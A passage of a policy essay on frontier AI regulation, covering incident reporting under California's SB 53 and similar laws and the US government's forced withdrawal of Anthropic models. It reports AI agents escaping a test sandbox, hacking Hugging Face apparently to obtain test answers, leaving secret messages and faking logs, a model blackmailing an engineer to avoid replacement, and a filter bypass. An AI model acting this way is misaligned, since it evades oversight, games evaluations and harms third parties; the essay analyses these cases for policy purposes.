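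New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Otherwise the three laws are nearly identical, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

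The European Union relies more on a regulator to read safety reports. Its code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Developers of the riskiest models send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, before release, a report on the model. They usually must also use outside evaluators. Deadlines for reporting incidents run from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

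### What an outsider can check in a system card

A system card can be hundreds of pages long, and outsiders can test some of its claims much more thoroughly than others. The statements below are invented but typical of those developers make.

| Statement in the card | What an outsider can check | Decision it could inform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The model scores 80% on a public coding test" | Almost everything, by running the test again | Which model a business buys |
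| "It refuses 99% of requests for help with dangerous pathogens" | Some of it, by trying similar requests | Whether a regulator asks to see the test |
| "With its safety filters off, it gives little help to weapon makers" | Very little, because customers can't turn the filters off | Whether release is safe |
| "During internal use, it did not try to evade monitoring" | Nothing, because the logs are private | Whether to let its agents work unsupervised |
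| "An independent group tested it before release" | Whether the group agrees, if its contract lets it speak | How far to trust the other statements |

The statements in a safety report that outsiders can check most easily are the ones that matter least for safety. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what it can do without filters and how it behaves when used inside the company. Only the developer can test the model without filters or read the logs of its internal use, unless it gives outsiders access.

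Outsiders can notice when a document is missing. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have violated SB 53 when it released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for "loss of control" dangers, but had not done so. The Midas Project could make this complaint without access to the models, by comparing what OpenAI had promised with what it had published.

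If an assessment is missing, the attorney general could seek a penalty, and a bank could wait for the assessment before letting the model's agents into its systems. But if OpenAI had published a short document concluding that the risk was low, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about, and the bank would have known little more about the danger.

Investors may read safety reports more critically than either. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about material risks, and the amounts involved can be far larger than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

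### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the hack

The July hack began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had switched off their safety filters and confined them to an isolated network with one indirect connection to the outside. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that connection and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16, days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

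At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
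- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Nobody died or was injured, so the official was clearly right about loss of control. The rule on deception is less clear. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that some of the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not whether models would deceive OpenAI, so a stricter official could have argued that the exception for tests didn't apply. The state would still have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

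Legislators chose this narrow definition deliberately. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made risk assessments of models in internal use confidential, so developers send only summaries to the state.

Requiring that harm has already occurred makes sense for deciding whom to punish, but much less for collecting warnings, because a regulator who wants to prevent the first disaster needs to hear about near misses. If New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition as California, they may miss the same kinds of incident when their laws take effect in January.

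### How the other incidents came out

The Hugging Face hack was one of several incidents that outsiders learned about without help from SB 53.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | How it came out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a German website | May | A news report in September |
| An OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system | June | Australia's government learned of it in September |
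| OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face detected and announced it |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website | May and August | Anthropic told the government and published an account in October |

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of such incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. AI firms may have had other incidents that nobody has found. KQED points out that an escape could have occurred even if the developer didn't announce one.

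The Australian case shows a problem that a wider definition wouldn't solve. SB 53 sends reports to a California office and does not require developers to tell victims. The 15-day deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its agents loosely may not have to report for months. New York's shorter deadline doesn't fix this delay. A duty to monitor agents and notify victims promptly would have been more useful to Australia than a faster report to California.

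EU law did somewhat better. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face hack. But OpenAI didn't report a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of open-source code, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* attributes this partly to legal uncertainty about what counts as a serious incident. The AI Act's definition focuses on results such as death, damaged health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in that causes none of these is a borderline case.

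Even a prompt report may not explain what went wrong. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), state laws don't specify what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence a developer must keep. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the hack, but only for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem, Mission Local reports. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about what the agents did but much less about whether OpenAI ignored early warnings.

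### What changed in the first year

Nobody appears to have published a systematic check of whether developers complied with SB 53 in its first year. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, without naming companies. Under the current threshold, the first summary may include few incidents or none.

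The best measure of developers' openness, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, predates the law. Led by Stanford researchers, the project scores large developers on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The project's paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the 2025 average as 40. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet.

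That fall is hard to interpret because the researchers added new indicators, made several old ones more demanding and changed which companies they scored. Four of the 13 companies in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the index. If those four averaged 20, for example, the other nine would have averaged about 50, and the newcomers would account for roughly half of the decline. The rest could come from the harder indicators, greater secrecy or both. The index shows that voluntary disclosure left large gaps, which is a reason to require disclosure, but it can't show whether SB 53 has narrowed those gaps.

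The clearest change in a company's conduct followed disclosures that the law had not required. After the hack became public, OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules. It also asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had once opposed the law, but since it had already been embarrassed by disclosure, it had something to gain from making its rivals disclose as well.

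OpenAI's proposal would cover only conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face hack fits that description well. But Anthropic's model filled in a form on a government website, and the State Department said its systems were never compromised, so the rule probably would not have covered that incident.

Published safety frameworks have not stopped developers from lowering their own standards. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies and campaigns for stricter rules, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Outsiders could notice these changes because the companies had put the promises in writing. SB 53 requires a company to explain a significant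 change to its framework, but does not require it to keep the stricter version.

Government officials have reacted more than the companies have. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that after Anthropic described the visa applications, a new White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Within days, the task force assigned an official to design a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents during training.

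### Disclosure as evidence for later rules

The main argument for SB 53 is that its disclosures could help legislators decide what to require next. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A disclosure rule lets developers design their own precautions for now, while officials collect evidence and check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues took the idea from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

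Supporters of lighter regulation also make this argument. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says timely disclosures give the state the data it needs to address new risks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when it is better to wait for evidence. Suppose a binding safety standard costs 10 a year, and dangerous incidents are equally likely to be common or rare. If they are common, the standard prevents 30 of harm a year, a net benefit of 20. If they are rare, it prevents 2, a net loss of 8. Adopting the standard now for five years is therefore worth 5 × (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 8) = 30 on average.

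Suppose the legislature requires disclosure for one year and then adopts the standard only if the reports show that incidents are common. If the reports are always accurate, waiting is worth 4 × 0.5 × 20 = 40, which is better than acting at once. But if the reports have only a 50% chance of showing that incidents are common when they are, waiting is worth 20, and the legislature should act at once. With these numbers, that chance must be at least 75% to justify waiting. A definition of "incident" that excludes near misses could easily push it below that.

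Waiting also becomes less attractive as the possible harm grows. If common incidents caused 100 units of harm a year that the standard could prevent, acting immediately would be worth 205 and waiting would be worth 180, even with perfect reports. For a risk such as an engineered epidemic, the harm from the first year without a standard could outweigh the value of all the later evidence.

In 2026 disclosure quickly provided evidence for new rules. In September Governor Newsom asked for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The resulting report came out on November 18, four months after Hugging Face announced the hack. It recommends safety standards set by the state, independent testing during training as well as before release, and wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor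 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). By December 1 four legislators had drafted bills based on the report. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised "independent verification" and "full incident reporting" (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

These events support disclosure in general more than they support SB 53. The evidence that moved officials came from a hacked company, journalists, outside researchers and developers who chose to speak. Much of it would probably have come out even if California had never passed the law.

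### Developers who mark their own work

SB 53 lets each developer set its own standard for adequate safety and then report whether it has met it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that a company could legally say it does essentially nothing about a risk because it considers it unimportant. Since a company can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, it also has a reason to promise less.

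Illinois's audits should help catch false or incomplete claims, because an auditor who can read internal logs can check statements in a system card that outsiders have to take on trust. But an audit that only checks whether a company follows its own framework can't strengthen a weak framework. It also matters who chooses the auditor. Under New York City's hiring law, employers choose and pay their auditors, and some employers withheld unfavorable results. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California has set up a scheme for certifying independent verifiers, but nothing requires developers to use one.

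Employees can reveal what a report leaves out, if the law protects them. California removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing it, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. RAISE has no whistleblower protections. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and summarize reports for company directors every quarter. The quarterly summaries may be the most useful requirement, because a director who has received a written warning can't easily claim ignorance later.

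### Why candor can cost a developer

A developer that looks hard for problems and reports them can appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look. Suppose two companies each have five agent escapes a year. One monitors closely, finds four and reports them all. The other finds one and reports it. Comparing the two totals would make the first company look four times as dangerous.

In 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a staged test in which the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The result made headlines worldwide. Anthropic later found that several other companies' models did the same in similar tests, but those companies had not published such a finding.

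The experiment with secret numbers suggests that many people won't distrust companies that report nothing, though in theory they should. Regulators could correct for this by making developers report how much they monitor, such as the share of agents' actions they log and review. Four incidents found while reviewing every action would then look better than one found while reviewing a tenth of them.

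Penalties should also be lower for developers that report incidents promptly and much higher for those that don't. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers it covers, so it does little to deter them from hiding an incident when reporting it might bring an investigation, lawsuits and lost customers.

Developers risk less by being candid in confidential reports, but researchers and rival developers can't learn from them. The state could instead publish a technical account of a flaw once the developer has fixed it.

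### Training data and the courts

California's training-data law, AB 2013, shows how little a public summary can reveal. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to state where their data came from and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information, but only at a high level. From a summary such as "publicly available text, some of it under copyright", a novelist can't learn whether a model was trained on her book, and a researcher can't learn whether the training data included material that could teach a model about pathogens.

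The novelist could use a detailed list to sue for copyright infringement, but a chatbot user who dislikes how a developer collected its data may find that every rival used similar sources. AB 2013 doesn't limit what developers may train on, so a company can accurately disclose a questionable source and keep using it.

Requiring more detail would increase developers' legal objections. In a challenge before the Ninth Circuit, xAI argues that AB 2013 forces it to give up trade secrets and compels it to speak. In 2024 the same court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because the reports would have compelled them to express opinions on contested subjects.

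Safety frameworks and risk assessments could face a similar challenge because they require a company to state its judgment on dangers that experts dispute. The November 2026 climate ruling, which allowed emissions reports but not risk assessments, suggests the same. An incident report is closer to an emissions figure because it records a fact, such as a model entering a system without permission on a certain date. It also goes to a state office instead of the public. Incident reporting is probably the easiest SB 53 requirement to defend under the First Amendment.

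KPMG (2026) warns that a December 2025 executive order or the White House's national AI policy could also override some state AI laws or lead to legal challenges to them. If that happened before Congress passed its own reporting requirement, US developers could go back to deciding for themselves which incidents to disclose.

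## Blocking the release of an AI model

California's SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a release, even if a developer's test results are alarming. Preventing people from using a dangerous capability requires a ban, which can forbid a developer to release a model or, in the most ambitious proposals, to build it. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models three days after their release.

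### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Defenders need that skill to find and fix flaws, but attackers can use it to break in. President Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed the National Security Agency to set a classified threshold of hacking ability and gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models above it. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing.

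On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that blocked dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Late on June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreigner could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

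On June 26 the department let a list of organizations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power, and staff to help with testing. The department kept the right to require a license again, according to the German broadcaster DW.

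OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, but only to about 20 companies, because the White House had asked it to stagger the release. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI released the model to everyone on July 9, after further government tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted."

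OpenAI could legally have refused, but an official had told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government sent Anthropic the letter after failing to persuade the company to pause its release. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary route.

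Critics on both left and right describe this as licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. The label seems fair, because a request works like a licensing rule if the government has just shown what it may do to a company that refuses. The government finished the framework in August but hadn't published it by October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

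### What danger the government cited

| Who gave the reason | Danger | Evidence made public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce Department, in the June 12 letter | Military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models | None |
| An official speaking to Axios | Another company had bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, and the government's own systems weren't ready | None |
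| Kessler, speaking to Congress | The government's own evaluation found risks in spreading the model | None |
| Anthropic, describing the government's concern | Someone had found a narrow way around Fable's filters | A summary of Anthropic's tests |

The account of the letter comes from a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. This is consistent with the Reuters account, because a letter can name a feared user without explaining what the model would let that user do.

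Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers found the bypass. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could have checked the result.

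If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable barely reduced access to that particular ability. But officials may have feared that a better bypass of Fable's filters could give anyone the underlying model's full skill at exploiting software. Anthropic says this model, which Mythos shares, is better at it than nearly all human experts. Outsiders can't judge how likely such a bypass was without the government's evaluation. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether the capability was unique to these models and whether it had tested every model against the same standard. The department doesn't appear to have answered publicly.

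### What the withdrawal achieved

Nobody has shown that the withdrawal prevented an attack, though a prevented attack would be hard to detect. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. No public information shows whether the government did so in those 18 days.

Anthropic did train a new filter for its product, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless programming work. The ban also took a defensive tool away from allied countries.

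Some users may have moved to Chinese models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* used data from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between more than 400 models. In the last week of June, Chinese models on OpenRouter processed 25 trillion tokens (small chunks of text), more than double the figure at the end of May and 78% more than American models did. According to the article, companies feared another sudden shutdown.

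The ban probably explains only part of that growth. Chinese models can cost as little as one-twentieth as much, and the Chinese company Z.ai released a strong new one in mid-June. The four most-used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese around the week of the withdrawal, according to Fortune (2026). The figures don't show how many of Fable's users moved to an older American model.

### When learning from mistakes comes too late

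Most disclosure rules rely on people to learn of a danger and then avoid it. A patient whose hospital shuts down after a cyberattack didn't choose the AI model that the attackers used and never read its system card. Disclosure can protect that patient only if the developer or a regulator acts on it before the attack.

Some mistakes also can't be undone. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours because the model ran on computers the company controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can't get them back, because anyone with a copy can keep running the model. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the epidemic would continue after the developer withdrew the model.

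Even a small risk of disaster could justify delaying a model's release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each month of delay does users 1 unit of harm and a disaster would do 10,000. A three-month delay would then do 3 units of harm. If tests during the delay have a 50% chance of finding the danger in time, the delay is justified when the chance of disaster is above 3 / (0.5 × 10,000), or 0.06%.

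This argument can justify almost any halt, since anyone can imagine a larger disaster. Delay can also do irreversible harm. A sick person may die waiting for a treatment the model would have helped to find, or an attacker may find a security flaw before a defender does. Supporters of a ban therefore need evidence that a particular model makes a disaster more likely.

### Proposals and powers to block a model

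California's legislature passed a ban of this kind in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would also have needed the ability to shut down every copy they controlled. They would have judged the risk themselves, without an official's advance approval, and the attorney general could have sued those that judged badly. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that singling out the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

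Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, limit the model's availability, or take it off the EU market. The Commission's AI Office can first demand access to the model, including its source code, to evaluate the risk. Except in urgent cases, the developer gets at least ten working days to respond, compared with Anthropic's 90 minutes, and it can go to court. The Commission doesn't appear to have withdrawn any model yet. Its power applies only within the EU, so someone elsewhere could still use a withdrawn model to attack a European target.

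Some campaigners want to stop development itself. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

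Supporters focus on development because a very capable model might cause harm before its developer releases it. The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 gives that worry some support. OpenAI was still testing the models that broke in, so a ban on releasing them would not have prevented the hack.

### Capabilities are hard to define and measure

A ban on a capability has to specify which models have it. The computing power used in training is the easiest measure, since a developer knows it before training starts, but Tech Policy Press describes it as "a screen, not a definition of risk". A developer can stay just below a compute limit, or add abilities afterward with extra training that takes little compute. Better algorithms also make a fixed limit less useful. If efficiency triples every year, two years later a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.1 × 10²⁵,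 a ninth as many.

Testing what a model can do is more direct, but a poor result may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes tests on the code of two web browsers. The model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack by itself "under the conditions tested". OpenAI rated the model below its most serious danger level for hacking. An attacker with better tools, or the skill to help the model past the step where it got stuck, might do better. OpenAI acknowledges that such thresholds can't capture every way people may use a model.

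An ability can also be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it. Anthropic describes the technique behind the June withdrawal as essentially asking the model to read a specific program's code and fix any flaws. The program's owner and an intruder could both make that request. A ban on finding software flaws would stop the owner as well as the intruder, so restricting this ability to trusted users makes more sense than removing it from every model.

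A ban on superintelligence has a worse measurement problem, because developers would have to build a model before anyone could test whether it is superintelligent. Some proposals limit computing power instead, and those limits would have to fall as algorithms improve.

### Open models follow within months

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights for anyone to download. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

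With a gap that short, blocking one company's closed model mostly gives defenders extra time to fix flaws. Suppose attackers using the blocked model would cause 100 units of harm a month, and an equally capable open model arrives after six months. The block prevents 600 units of harm. After that, attackers cause 100 units a month if nobody has fixed anything, but only 20 if defenders have fixed the flaws responsible for 80% of the harm.

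Defenders can repair more during that head start if they have the blocked model, which is a good reason to give it to selected defenders before the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The June 12 letter worked against this because it required Anthropic to cut off the defenders as well.

The gap might widen if governments blocked more releases. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which they couldn't do with a model they had no access to. In mid-June Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of training models this way on a large scale, according to KrASIA.

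Blocking open models is much harder. Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the federal framework leaves them out. The leading Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer. Thorlin argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Khawam thinks controls can still work at the right chokepoints, as described in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). One chokepoint could be the cloud companies that run these models for customers, though people with enough hardware could run the models themselves.

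### Secret decisions can be arbitrary

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter to Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends companies private letters saying they need a license, usually to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never issued such a broad letter before. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision, because such letters don't require their review.

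Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration, which had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February. The government may have had sound reasons for the withdrawal, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it was a safety decision or retaliation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

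The Center for American Progress accepts that the withdrawal may have been legitimate but warns that a president could misuse the same power. For example, officials could secretly approve one party's national committee for early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other's. There is no sign that this has happened, but unpublished rules would make it hard to detect.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a way around a model's safeguards would help attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding the criteria for blocking a model. A government could publish the threshold, explain how a company can get a block lifted, and show the sensitive evidence to a judge. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a power to block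 unsafe releases if the process is transparent and set out in law. Kessler expects more rules on releases, but told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

A ban may also need clear rules to survive in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. When American courts allow officials to license speech, they generally require clear standards, quick decisions and prompt court review, all of which would have benefited Anthropic in June.

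### A test result that triggers a halt

A legislature could combine disclosure with a ban by requiring developers to report the results of specified tests to a regulator and banning release when a result is above a set threshold. The ban would last until the developer fixed the problem or the model passed a second test. Because every developer would face the same threshold, officials would have less room to favor or punish one of them.

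The June executive order creates a test and a threshold, which are part of this design. But the benchmark is classified, and exceeding the threshold leads only to voluntary access. More access alone would not have prevented the dispute over Fable, because Anthropic had worked with the government to test the filters for weeks before the release. The two sides had not agreed on which test result should stop the release.

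A threshold is useful only if the score tracks the danger. Anthropic has proposed four criteria for judging how serious a bypass is, and they could also help regulators score a model's abilities:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

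If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the Amazon technique would have scored close to zero on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things.

Testers would need good tools, enough time, and access to the model without its filters. They would also need to check whether the model performs below its ability when it detects a test. The threshold should be somewhat below the level of danger, since attackers may get more out of a model than testers did. It should be lower still for a developer that plans to publish the weights, because it can't withdraw them later.

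Even an accurate test would halt many safe models if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 500 models are dangerous, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It would halt 9 dangerous models and 49 safe ones. A second, independent test of the same accuracy would clear about 44 of the 49 safe models, but also about one of the 9 dangerous ones. Halts therefore need to be short, with a second test ready to start immediately.

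A developer that runs its own tests has a strong reason to get a low score, because a high one blocks the release. It also has a reason to hide a bad result, as some New York employers did with their bias audits. The regulator should therefore choose the tester and treat a missing result as a failure. Some tests also have to happen before the developer lets a model act on its own inside the company, and the developer should repeat them after any major change.

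The law should also require regulators to review a halt on a closed model's release when an equally capable open model appears. Continuing the halt would then protect few people and could push users toward a model with no filters or monitoring.
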